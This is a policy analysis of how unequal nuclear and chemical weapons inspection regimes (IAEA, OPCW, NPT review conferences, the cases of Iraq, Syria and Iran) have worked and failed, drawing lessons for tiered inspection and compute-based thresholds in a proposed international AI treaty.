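The Iran deal, which has the fourth-highest score, shows that deep inspection is possible without reciprocity. The IAEA watched Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran gained no right to see inside anyone else's. Iran accepted these one-sided inspections mainly in return for relief from economic sanctions, although Wan and colleagues include the deal among the treaties that symmetry made possible. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran later cut back the inspectors' access.

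### What each tier can trade

This suggests that the most heavily inspected group in a tiered treaty should consist of states with roughly similar capabilities, so that each has something the others badly want to see. Two states with 50 large data centres each could exchange ten visits a year on equal terms. A state with one data centre could not offer the same exchange to a state with 50. Equal quotas would be no use to the smaller state, and quotas proportional to the number of sites would make the larger state reveal far more than it learned.

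Unequal parties therefore need to trade inspection for something else. The NPT offered access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the Iran deal offered relief from sanctions. A powerful state can offer such things to a weaker one more easily than the reverse. This is a serious problem for any treaty meant to inspect the most capable states hardest, unless at least two of them are close enough in capability to want access to each other's sites.

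Even among equals, reciprocal inspection lasts only while both governments want it. When Russia shut out American inspectors, nobody else had the right to go in. A quarrel with any one country is less likely to disrupt Japan's inspections, because the IAEA carries them out on behalf of all its members. States in a top tier could inspect each other and also admit an international body, as Argentina and Brazil do, so that some inspection would continue if they stopped inspecting each other.

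## What have unequal inspection systems failed to see?

Every inspection system has blind spots, meaning activity relevant to the treaty that its rules do not reach or are unlikely to detect. The nuclear and chemical treaties have had four kinds:

- undeclared sites, which a state hides although it has a duty to report them
- sites below a threshold, which are too small or too unfinished for the rules to cover
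- exempt sites, which a state's legal status keeps closed to inspectors
- refused access, where a state shuts inspectors out, leaves the treaty or never joins it

It is tempting to blame all four on unequal treatment of states, but that clearly caused only the exemptions.

### Iraq's other buildings

Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, was Iraq's main nuclear research centre. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors went there about twice a year to check reactor fuel in the few buildings Iraq had declared. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. They revived a wartime American method of separating uranium isotopes with large magnets and began installing the machines at a secret plant north of Baghdad.

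The inspectors correctly found that all of Iraq's declared nuclear fuel was accounted for. According to an analysis by Harvard's Belfer Center, the IAEA expected any secret programme to have links to the declared one, so checks on declared material would expose it. Iraq's secret programme had no obvious links. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to let them go wherever they wanted. Allied bombing earlier that year had missed much of the programme, which suggests that foreign intelligence agencies did not know its extent either.

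Iraq had the full duties of a non-nuclear-weapon state but received far fewer inspections than West Germany because it had much less declared material. Inspecting Iraq as often as West Germany would not have helped, because inspectors would have counted the same fuel in the same buildings. Inspectors needed a reason to suspect the building next door and a practical right to enter it, which the Additional Protocol now gives them in states that accept it.

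### The locations Syria left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. As a declared possessor of chemical weapons, it faced the convention's heaviest inspections. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all 27 production facilities Syria declared were destroyed, as were all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014.

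The OPCW never accepted Syria's chemical weapons declaration as complete. The OPCW (2024) was concerned about weapons that Syria might not have declared, and about declared weapons whose fate it could not verify. Its staff had identified 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors visit undeclared sites. By May 2026 the OPCW had listed more than 100 places that may have been involved in the weapons programme, beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. If all of them prove relevant, Syria declared only about a fifth of the total. Inspectors had visited just over 20 of these additional places and thought Syria might have had a duty to declare at least four.

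Inspectors in Syria found chemical weapons as well as paperwork. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* refers to evidence of nerve agent at a previously undeclared site. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

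Even with a cooperative government, inspectors could arrive too late. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says that former weapons experts told the organisation in August 2025 about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the visit until January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said they had ended up at a scrapyard.

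Syria had received more attention from inspectors than almost any other member, so lighter treatment does not explain the failure. The inspections started from a list that Assad's government had written. Unlike the IAEA in Iraq, the OPCW knew for years that the list was wrong, but it lacked the cooperation needed to correct it. No member asked for a challenge inspection. A change of government finally helped by giving the OPCW access to former officials and more than 50,000 pages of documents.

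Syria also hid a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 when it was nearly finished. According to the Belfer Center, Syria cleared the site, allowed one visit and then refused any more, and the IAEA never used its power to request a special inspection. This case also progressed after Assad's fall. *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), a British statement to the IAEA's board, credits the new government with helping to resolve questions that had been open for fifteen years.

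### Too small or too early to report

Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz when an exiled opposition group exposed it in August 2002. Iran had not told the IAEA about the plant, but it did not yet have to. It was still under the original six-month rule for design information, which let a government build for years without reporting anything.

Iran accepted the earlier deadline, modified Code 3.1, in 2003 but stopped applying it in February 2021. It has since announced new reactors without giving the IAEA their designs. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply the rule.

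Small amounts of material can matter too. In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds from China, but it did not admit this to the IAEA until 2003. The compounds contained roughly 1.3 tonnes of natural uranium, or 13 per cent of a significant quantity (about one bomb's worth). Iran argued that it had no duty to report such a small import, and the IAEA disagreed. Iranian scientists had used the compounds to practise making uranium metal and to test centrifuges. A significant quantity is a sensible unit for detecting theft from a store, but a state can learn the techniques with much less.

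The gap is wider for chemical weapons. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW notes that laboratories have been able to make it since the 1990s and that it is more toxic than VX. The convention's schedules do not list it, and the declaration threshold for most unscheduled organic chemicals is 200 tonnes a year. A laboratory could therefore make a lethal amount without becoming liable to routine industry inspection.

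These thresholds treat sites unequally, but they apply to rich and poor states alike. Removing them would make every small laboratory reportable. The OPCW already visits only a small fraction of the unscheduled-chemical sites each year, so a much longer list would make a visit to any one site even less likely.

### Military stocks that nobody may count

According to the Belfer Center, all nuclear material outside the nine nuclear-armed states is legally subject to IAEA safeguards, but the military material inside them is not. Outside analysts estimate that this military material includes about 140 tonnes of plutonium for weapons and well over 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, nearly all of it in the United States and Russia.

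A hundred and forty tonnes of military plutonium make 17,500 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each, and a thousand tonnes of military uranium enriched to 90 per cent make another 36,000. The total is more than 50,000, compared with over 200,000 under safeguards worldwide. Most safeguarded material is in spent fuel, which a state would have to process before making a bomb, while much of the military material is ready for use.

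The United States and Britain have published totals for their military stocks, but China, France and Russia have not. Analysts' estimates of Russia's highly enriched uranium have been uncertain by about 120 tonnes in either direction, which is more than 4,000 significant quantities. The IAEA would investigate if a single significant quantity disappeared in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Unequal law is directly responsible here, and equal safeguards would reveal a great deal, though not everything. When the United States published its plutonium accounts in 1996, its measured stock was 2.8 tonnes smaller than its records implied, a difference of 350 significant quantities. Decades of measurement error and processing losses can explain such a gap, but inspectors arriving now could not easily prove that they explain this one. This uncertainty matters little while each side has thousands of warheads,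 but it would matter a lot if governments agreed to keep only a few dozen.

### Iran shuts inspectors out

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974, but the IAEA's access has shrunk sharply since 2021. That February, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors, so the agency no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has. Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants until 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites.

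The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July an Iranian law suspended cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November. On 20 November the board adopted a resolution asking for detailed reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026 and stopped inspections again.

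Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the June 2025 attacks left 13 of them unaffected. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power plant. Bushehr is one of the country's less worrying sites because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent.

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium when the bombing began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. The agency cannot say how much remains or where it is. Iran told the agency as the strikes began that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and promised to explain them later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* In February 2026 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance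 to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium.

Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. The IAEA said in November that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

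Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and says it will resume its safeguards duties when conditions allow. Speaking for Britain, France, Germany and the United States in September, Farrey had argued that no technical or safety reason kept inspectors out and that Iran had no right to suspend its safeguards agreement (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

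Iran has good reason to fear attack after two bombing campaigns. But a government hiding material for a bomb would also refuse inspectors, so outsiders cannot tell whether Iran's motive is fear or concealment.

Neither the United States nor Israel has to open all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection, which adds to Iran's grievance. But equal duties would probably not have kept the inspectors in. New START gave Russia and the United States equal rights, and Russia still shut American inspectors out. Early detection does not guarantee access either. The Belfer Center points out that the IAEA discovered soon after inspections began in North Korea that the government had not declared earlier nuclear activities. North Korea is still the only country to have violated the NPT and gone on to acquire nuclear weapons.

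A refusal at least warns other governments. They know Iran's uranium is unaccounted for, but in 1990 they did not know how much there was to look for in Iraq.

### Likely sites or random ones?

Inspectors with few visits to make can concentrate on the sites where cheating seems most likely, but a government that can predict their choices will cheat somewhere else.

Suppose a state has 100 declared chemical plants, ten of them well suited to making nerve agent. If no inspector comes, a secret project has an 80 per cent chance of success at one of those ten and a 40 per cent chance at one of the other 90. Inspectors can visit ten plants a year and always find the project if they visit the plant where it is. The government knows how inspectors divide their visits between the two groups, but not which plants they will pick.

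| How inspectors divide ten visits | Chance of success at a suitable plant | Chance of success at an unsuitable plant |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every plant | 72% | 36% |
| All ten at suitable plants | 0% | 40% |
| Six at suitable plants, four at others | 32% | 38% |

A plain lottery is by far the worst plan, because the government can use a suitable plant and succeed 72 per cent of the time. Sending every inspector to suitable plants cuts the government's best chance to 40 per cent, and the mixed plan cuts it slightly further, to 38 per cent. Once six visits go to suitable plants, the government has a better chance at the other plants, so a seventh visit to a suitable plant achieves nothing.

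The random visits deter only a little in this example, since four visits cover few of the 90 plants. They also test whether inspectors have judged the plants correctly. If inspectors never visit "unsuitable" plants, they will not find out that some of them are suitable, so the OPCW has good reason to keep using a small share of its inspections on low-scoring sites.

Neither method can select a site that is missing from the list. The secret buildings at Tuwaitha and Syria's undeclared weapons stores had no chance of a routine visit. Any inspectorate, including one that had to find hidden AI data centres, therefore needs a second list that the inspected state did not write. Inspectors can compile it using satellite images, trade records, accounts from former employees and other governments' intelligence.

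Routine inspection uses up most of the staff and money needed to compile that list. The Belfer Center puts the IAEA's yearly safeguards budget at a little over 3 per cent of the New York police department's budget, and argues that governments must share intelligence to make up for the shortfall. Russia's worry about false or biased information applies with some force to shared intelligence. The Belfer Center answers that inspectors can readily test a tip about a particular place by going there, and that an honest state gains by letting them.

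Inspection works only if governments wait for the result. By March 2003 inspectors had returned to Iraq and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, relying partly on intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong.

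## Do unequal duties cause resentment, and does resentment keep states out?

Inspectors also miss whatever happens in a state that never lets them in. Critics of unequal treaties argue that the inequality itself leads governments to refuse. Their argument has three steps:

1. Governments that must accept heavy inspection think it unfair that others accept little.
2. Some of them therefore join late, stay out or turn down further duties.
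3. The treaty ends up with fewer members, or with weaker inspection, than it would otherwise have had.

The NPT offers the longest record for testing whether unequal duties cause resentment and whether that resentment keeps states out. Governments have complained about its unequal inspections, but those that held back from joining usually had other reasons too.

### West Germany, Italy and Japan hold back

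In 1967 the American and British governments offered to open their civilian plants to inspection, to calm fears of industrial espionage and unfair competition. Euratom's non-nuclear members wanted more and, according to an account published by the IAEA, asked the agency to treat Euratom's safeguards as equal to its own and to exempt them from its inspections.

Three of the governments with most to lose, West Germany, Italy and Japan, won a good deal before they ratified the treaty.

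| Complaint | Concession |
|---|---|
| Inspectors might learn industrial secrets | Routine access only to agreed points in a plant |
| American and British competitors would escape inspection | The voluntary offers of 1967 |
| Inspection would cost money and interrupt work | Yearly limits on inspection, with the IAEA paying its own inspectors |
| Euratom's members would face two inspectorates | A joint agreement in which the IAEA makes use of Euratom's work |
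| Japan might get worse terms than Euratom's members | Terms no less favourable than theirs |
| The treaty would bind its members for ever | A first term of 25 years |

The United States took some of these complaints seriously early on. An American briefing paper, *The President's Trip to Germany (Chancellor Adenauer's Funeral), April 1967* (1967), lists West German suggestions that Washington had already put into the draft.

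Inspection was probably not West Germany's main objection, however. Many politicians in Bonn did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently while the Soviet Union blocked German reunification. In *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Hughes (1967), the State Department's head of intelligence, thought that Bonn might be trying to block the treaty without taking the blame. That October, a West German diplomat gave American officials a list of Bonn's five wishes, which the State Department (1967) recorded: a treaty of limited duration, protection from Soviet blackmail, an acceptable article on safeguards, "more balanced rights and obligations", and no recognition of East Germany. Only the wish about safeguards was specifically about inspection.

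German officials disagreed about how much the espionage worry still mattered. Australian diplomats reported in a *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs* that one German ambassador had called it a dead issue and that a colleague, Ramisch, had contradicted him. Ramisch also told them that Germany had wanted much lighter checks on uranium mining but had not pressed the point because it mattered little to German interests.

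West Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 or early 1970, but West Germany and Italy ratified it only in May 1975, and Japan in June 1976. West Germany had announced that it would postpone ratification until the European Commission negotiated an inspection agreement with the IAEA that left the rights of Euratom and its members intact. IALANA, an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear weapons, reproduces the statement in *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020).

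Euratom, its members and the IAEA signed their agreement in April 1973. The dispute over inspection therefore accounts directly for about three and a half of the five and a half years between West Germany's signature and its ratification. Parliaments needed some of the remaining time to approve the agreement. West Germany and Italy ratified three days before the treaty's first Review Conference opened, which suggests they wanted to attend as full members.

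Unequal inspection delayed these states but kept none of them out. The concessions probably did more lasting harm to the inspection system than the delay did. Allies of the United States had asked for limits on inspection to protect their companies, so inspectors could routinely visit only agreed points in declared plants. This left them poorly placed to find Iraq's secret programme.

### India's refusal

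India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American documents summarised in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* attribute its refusal mainly to security. China had tested a bomb in 1964, Pakistan was hostile, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi saw no alternative to keeping the nuclear weapons option open. According to the same documents, Pakistan would not join without India, and neither Argentina nor Chile would join without Brazil. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, but it also wanted the "peaceful" nuclear explosives that the treaty forbade.

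India's best-known complaint of unfairness came much later, in 1998, when Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, published the essay "Against Nuclear Apartheid" a few months after India tested nuclear weapons. The phrase "nuclear apartheid" referred to the division between states that are allowed to have nuclear weapons and states that are not. Inspecting every power reactor in the United States would not have changed that division.

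Ten years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against selling nuclear goods to states without comprehensive safeguards. India put more of its civilian plants under IAEA inspection because it got this trade in exchange, even though the NPT stayed as unequal as before. But supporters of the fairness argument can point out that India also got terms much like those of the five nuclear-weapon states, including the right to decide which plants were civilian.

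### Slower uptake of the Additional Protocol

The NPT has 191 parties, so resentment has not kept many states out. The Additional Protocol is a better test because an NPT member can refuse it without breaking the treaty.

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons (73 per cent) had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force at the end of 2024. Another 47 had only the comprehensive agreement, and four had neither. At the NPT's Review Conference in May 2026, Japan put the number with both at 140, including Guinea and Somalia. Canada said that 142 treaty members had ratified a protocol, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Main Committee II* (2026).

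The protocol has grown somewhat more slowly than the NPT did. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and had about 140 parties by 1990, 22 years later. The protocol took 29 years to reach the same number, even though more states existed by then.

Counting the states without a protocol exaggerates resentment. Most of them have little nuclear industry, and some probably have no political objection but lack the staff to prepare the reports. Japan offered at the conference to help governments that have difficulty applying their protocols. The refusals that matter most for detection come from a few states with nuclear plants or serious plans to build them.

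### What the refusing governments say

Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress towards disarmament. In May 2026 its delegate asked the conference to describe the protocol as voluntary in its document and to delete the paragraph urging states to adopt it. Argentina rejected any description of the protocol as the current verification standard and objected to the words "as soon as possible", which it thought set a deadline.

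Saudi Arabia argued that the NPT requires no inspections beyond those in a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The first draft of the document included a statement that such an agreement alone gives limited assurance about undeclared activities. The Saudi delegate objected that this statement would discriminate between states, although the IAEA agrees with the draft about what it can conclude without an Additional Protocol.

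Egypt cites the 2010 Review Conference as a reason for states without nuclear weapons to wait before accepting protocols. In the United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024), its delegate says the conference agreed that protocols should apply universally *only* once nuclear weapons are gone. The 2010 text does not contain the word "only". The relevant passage is about civilian plants in the nuclear-weapon states, and it can equally mean that those states should accept full inspection after they disarm.

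These governments also have interests that a fairer treaty would not remove.

| State | Reason that its diplomats give | Other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The protocol is voluntary, and disarmament should come first | Hidden centrifuges, and fuel for a nuclear submarine |
| Argentina | Members never agreed to make the protocol the standard | Its own enrichment industry, and equal treatment with Brazil |
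| Egypt | Universal protocols should follow disarmament | Israel's nuclear weapons and uninspected reactor |
| Saudi Arabia | The comprehensive agreement is enough | Nuclear power plans, and rivalry with Iran |

Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would quickly build a nuclear bomb if Iran did. A government that wants to keep that option open has a reason to avoid wider inspection even if the treaty treats everyone alike. Brazil's case is less alarming, but it would still want to protect its centrifuges even if every nuclear-armed state disarmed.

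The complaints may be sincere. One of Egypt's neighbours has an uninspected nuclear reactor, and Egypt has objected to that for decades. But it is hard to tell how much of a state's refusal comes from unfairness, because a government loses nothing by giving its most respectable reason.

### Anger at inspection and anger at the weapons

Diplomats often complain about unequal inspection and slow disarmament in the same speech, but the two complaints would need different remedies. More inspectors in American and Chinese power stations could satisfy a government that resents unequal inspection, while one that resents the weapons would want fewer warheads.

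Disarmament appears to cause much more anger than inspection duties. When Indonesia spoke for the non-aligned members in 2024, it listed eight concerns, and the first five were about nuclear weapons and the policies of the states that rely on them. In one of the other three, the members objected to any attempt by the IAEA to turn voluntary inspection measures into legal obligations. In another, they asked exporters to sell only to states with full safeguards, so they wanted stricter conditions for states outside the treaty.

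Some governments do complain directly about inspection itself. At the 2026 conference Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, proposed a new paragraph on wider safeguards at civilian plants in the nuclear-weapon states, so that the document would not focus only on states without nuclear weapons. Brazil supported the proposal. The voluntary offers are almost sixty years old, and governments are still asking for them to lead to wider safeguards.

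The New Agenda Coalition, a group that campaigns for disarmament, consists of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Four of the six have a protocol in force, or 67 per cent, which is close to the 73 per cent for all states without nuclear weapons. If anger at slow disarmament led governments to refuse inspection, the gap would probably be larger, though six countries are too few for a statistical test. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) also lists Austria, Indonesia, Mexico and New Zealand among the countries that consider the protocol an integral part of safeguards. All four have joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, so their governments evidently see no contradiction between demanding disarmament and accepting more inspection while they wait for it.

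### The Review Conference of 2026

NPT members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review how the treaty was working. Adopting a final document requires consensus. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft early to leave time for negotiation.

The argument over the protocol was mainly about what to call it. The first draft described the comprehensive agreement and the protocol as the "enhanced verification standard" for a state that has both. Australia, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom wanted similar or stronger wording. Russia joined Argentina, Brazil and Saudi Arabia in opposing such wording, and said the comprehensive agreement provided enough verification by itself.

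By the last revision, the text no longer included the phrase about a standard, and it described the decision to adopt a protocol as "voluntary" as well as "sovereign", according to the blog post *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (soldierofthepen, 2026). The text still encouraged every state to bring a protocol into force as soon as possible. The blog's author regrets the loss of the phrase, but both camps kept something they wanted.

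Governments also disagreed about the link between inspection and access to technology. On 18 May Australia and Japan, with support from several European states, wanted the document to tie peaceful nuclear energy to all the treaty's provisions, which would include safeguards. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, replied that the treaty already describes the right to peaceful nuclear energy and that the additions looked like new conditions on it, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026). Brazil, Iran and Russia also opposed the additions.

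Neither dispute caused the conference to fail. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on naming Iran in the paragraph about breaches of safeguards duties, and Iran refused. The paragraph ended by stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". In the last draft, it was the only paragraph still in brackets, which mark unsettled text. Viet concluded that he had no consensus and did not put the document forward.

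Iran objected partly because it saw discrimination. Two nuclear-armed states had bombed plants that Iran was obliged to open to inspectors, yet the last draft criticised Iran by name and not those states. Iran's delegate also cited, as proof of cooperation, that a quarter of the IAEA's inspections worldwide had taken place in Iran. That figure came from years when inspectors still had access. By the time of the conference, they could not verify Iran's most sensitive uranium, which was a concern regardless of whether Iran was treated unequally.

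*The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) calls Iran the immediate cause of the failure and slow disarmament the real one. It quotes the American closing statement, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Rauf, a former IAEA official, strongly blames the nuclear-weapon states, but other accounts support part of his case. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the disarmament section was cut most between the first and last drafts. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments.

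Unequal inspection was not the deciding issue in earlier failures either. The 1990 conference spent time on safeguards but broke down over disarmament, a nuclear test ban and promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, according to the Indian research institute IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference over a Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia had occupied.

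It is less clear how much a failed conference weakens the treaty. Members' legal duties continue, and inspectors keep working. By the IAEA's count, 121 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol at the end of 2015, so about 19 more had joined them by May 2026, despite three failed conferences. Elbahtimy (2026), who was there on the last day, rejects this reassurance in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, arguing that a treaty also depends on its members' willingness to invest in it. He writes that many of the NPT's traditional supporters had become indifferent to whether the weakened draft passed. That indifference would probably weaken the treaty slowly, for example when the IAEA next needs new powers, so the number of protocols would not yet reflect it.

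### Security, trade and pressure

The NPT's inequality has hardly changed since 1968, while its membership has grown to include almost every state. Something other than that inequality must therefore explain when states joined.

Argentina and Brazil had both called the NPT discriminatory. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after they had ended their nuclear rivalry and accepted full inspection. Brazil joined even though the treaty's members had extended it indefinitely since Argentina's accession, which made the unequal terms permanent. South Korea ratified in 1975, when the United States and Canada were making nuclear sales and loans conditional on ratification. Ukraine joined in 1994 in return for security assurances and compensation for the uranium in the Soviet warheads on its territory.

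NPT membership also brings a security benefit. Before the treaty, many governments considered building nuclear weapons, partly because they feared that others would. The Belfer Center argues that inspection removes much of that motive by showing each state what the others are doing. A government worried about its neighbour benefits from inspections of that neighbour, whether or not inspectors also visit American power stations.

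Statistical research on treaty membership helps only a little here. One study of 171 countries used an ordered logit model to estimate how a country's characteristics affect its chance of being in a higher or lower category of ratification. It found that common-law countries ratify fewer arms control treaties than civil-law countries. Another study, of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, found that pressure from other states in its region made a government more likely to commit to the ban, but only if it had already made non-proliferation commitments and did not think the ban would weaken its security.

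Both results suggest that governments respond to things besides fairness, but neither study was designed to measure resentment. Resentment of the NPT would be hard to measure because every non-nuclear-weapon state faces the same legal inequality, so researchers cannot compare members that have the grievance with members that do not.

Overall, security, trade and pressure explain NPT membership better than fairness does. Fairness probably matters more when a government loses little by refusing. Staying outside the NPT can cut a state off from most nuclear trade. Brazil loses much less by refusing the protocol, especially since the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepts Brazil's regional arrangement for now. If Brazil had to choose between refusing the protocol and keeping its nuclear imports, its complaint about disarmament might not determine its choice.

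### Which remedies helped?

The voluntary offers of 1967 were still only promises when they helped make the treaty acceptable to industrial states. West Germany, Italy and Japan had all ratified it before the British agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980. Few inspections followed, and the Arab Group's proposal in 2026 shows that the offers did not settle the complaint about unequal duties.

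There is better evidence for equal inspection of civilian plants. West Germany made an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA its condition for ratifying, and it ratified once it had one. Euratom also inspected the French competitors of German companies, so the arrangement directly addressed the commercial grievance. But it worked in a region that already had common institutions, and it did nothing about the difference in weapons.

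Sharing the cost has made less visible difference. Since the 1970s the IAEA has charged poorer members a reduced share of the safeguards budget. This removes an obvious reason to object, but no government is known to have joined because of it. The argument about money has since shifted to whether spending on safeguards reduces the IAEA's technical help to developing countries. In 2026 the Arab Group wanted an assurance that it would not, and Algeria asked for a strict balance between the two.

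Promises of disarmament have had the largest effect and the worst aftermath. In 1995 the nuclear-weapon states obtained the indefinite extension of the NPT as part of a package that included new disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Rauf describes the resolution as essential to the Arab states' agreement. Thirty-one years later, Israel is still outside the treaty and no such zone exists. The promises secured the treaty's permanent extension, but they also gave Egypt and Brazil a lasting argument against accepting anything further.

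The 2026 conference considered a more modest remedy. Earlier drafts would have had the nuclear-weapon states present reports on their disarmament and discuss them with the other members in open session. The last draft made the presentations private and limited them to the next review cycle. The conference ended without agreement, so even this weaker version was not adopted, and the next conference will not meet until 2031.

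## What could an AI inspectorate measure to set its level of inspection?

An AI treaty could base inspection on what a site or a state is able to do, and move states between tiers as that changes, so it would not need a permanent list of privileged states like the NPT's. The inspectorate would then need something to measure. The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb.

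AI has no agreed counterpart. Physicists can estimate how much plutonium a bomb takes, but nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Their paper includes a draft treaty that, like most such proposals, relies on counting computation. An inspectorate could count the operations used to train a model or the chips at a site, or test what the finished model can do.

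### Four proposals, a thousandfold apart

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying an AI agreement. Four set thresholds: the draft by Scher and colleagues, and three proposals from 2025, which are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The other four focus on methods of checking and don't specify thresholds.

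Some of the thresholds limit processing speed, in FLOP per second. The table converts these to H100 chips at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed banned above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None | None | None |
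| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The strictest proposed ban on training starts at a thousandth of the compute level of the two most lenient. By comparison, critics of the IAEA's significant quantities wanted to cut them to about an eighth of their current values. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would ban a new run of that size, while Miotti and colleagues would not require a licence for it on grounds of training compute.

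The gap comes partly from different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress close to its 2025 level, and they chose low thresholds because they think setting one too high would be disastrous. But the gap also reflects ignorance about how much training is dangerous.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is a useful measure because models trained in the same way become more capable as it rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. Its central estimate is that ten times as much compute raises a model's score by about 0.39 units, or about two-thirds of the 0.56-unit lead of OpenAI's GPT-5 over GPT-4.5.

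At first only the developer knows how much compute a training run took, but inspectors can compare its figure with the upper limit that a chip count gives. If a site could have performed 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month and its owner declares a training run of 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, inspectors need an explanation for the other 80 per cent of its capacity. The IAEA similarly looks for nuclear material unaccounted for, but a data centre can have an innocent reason for a much larger gap than a fuel plant can, because it may spend most of its time answering users' questions.

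Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include ways to check the declaration itself. Three would have inspectors rerun declared work to see whether it gives the same result, and four would use cryptographic records of training.

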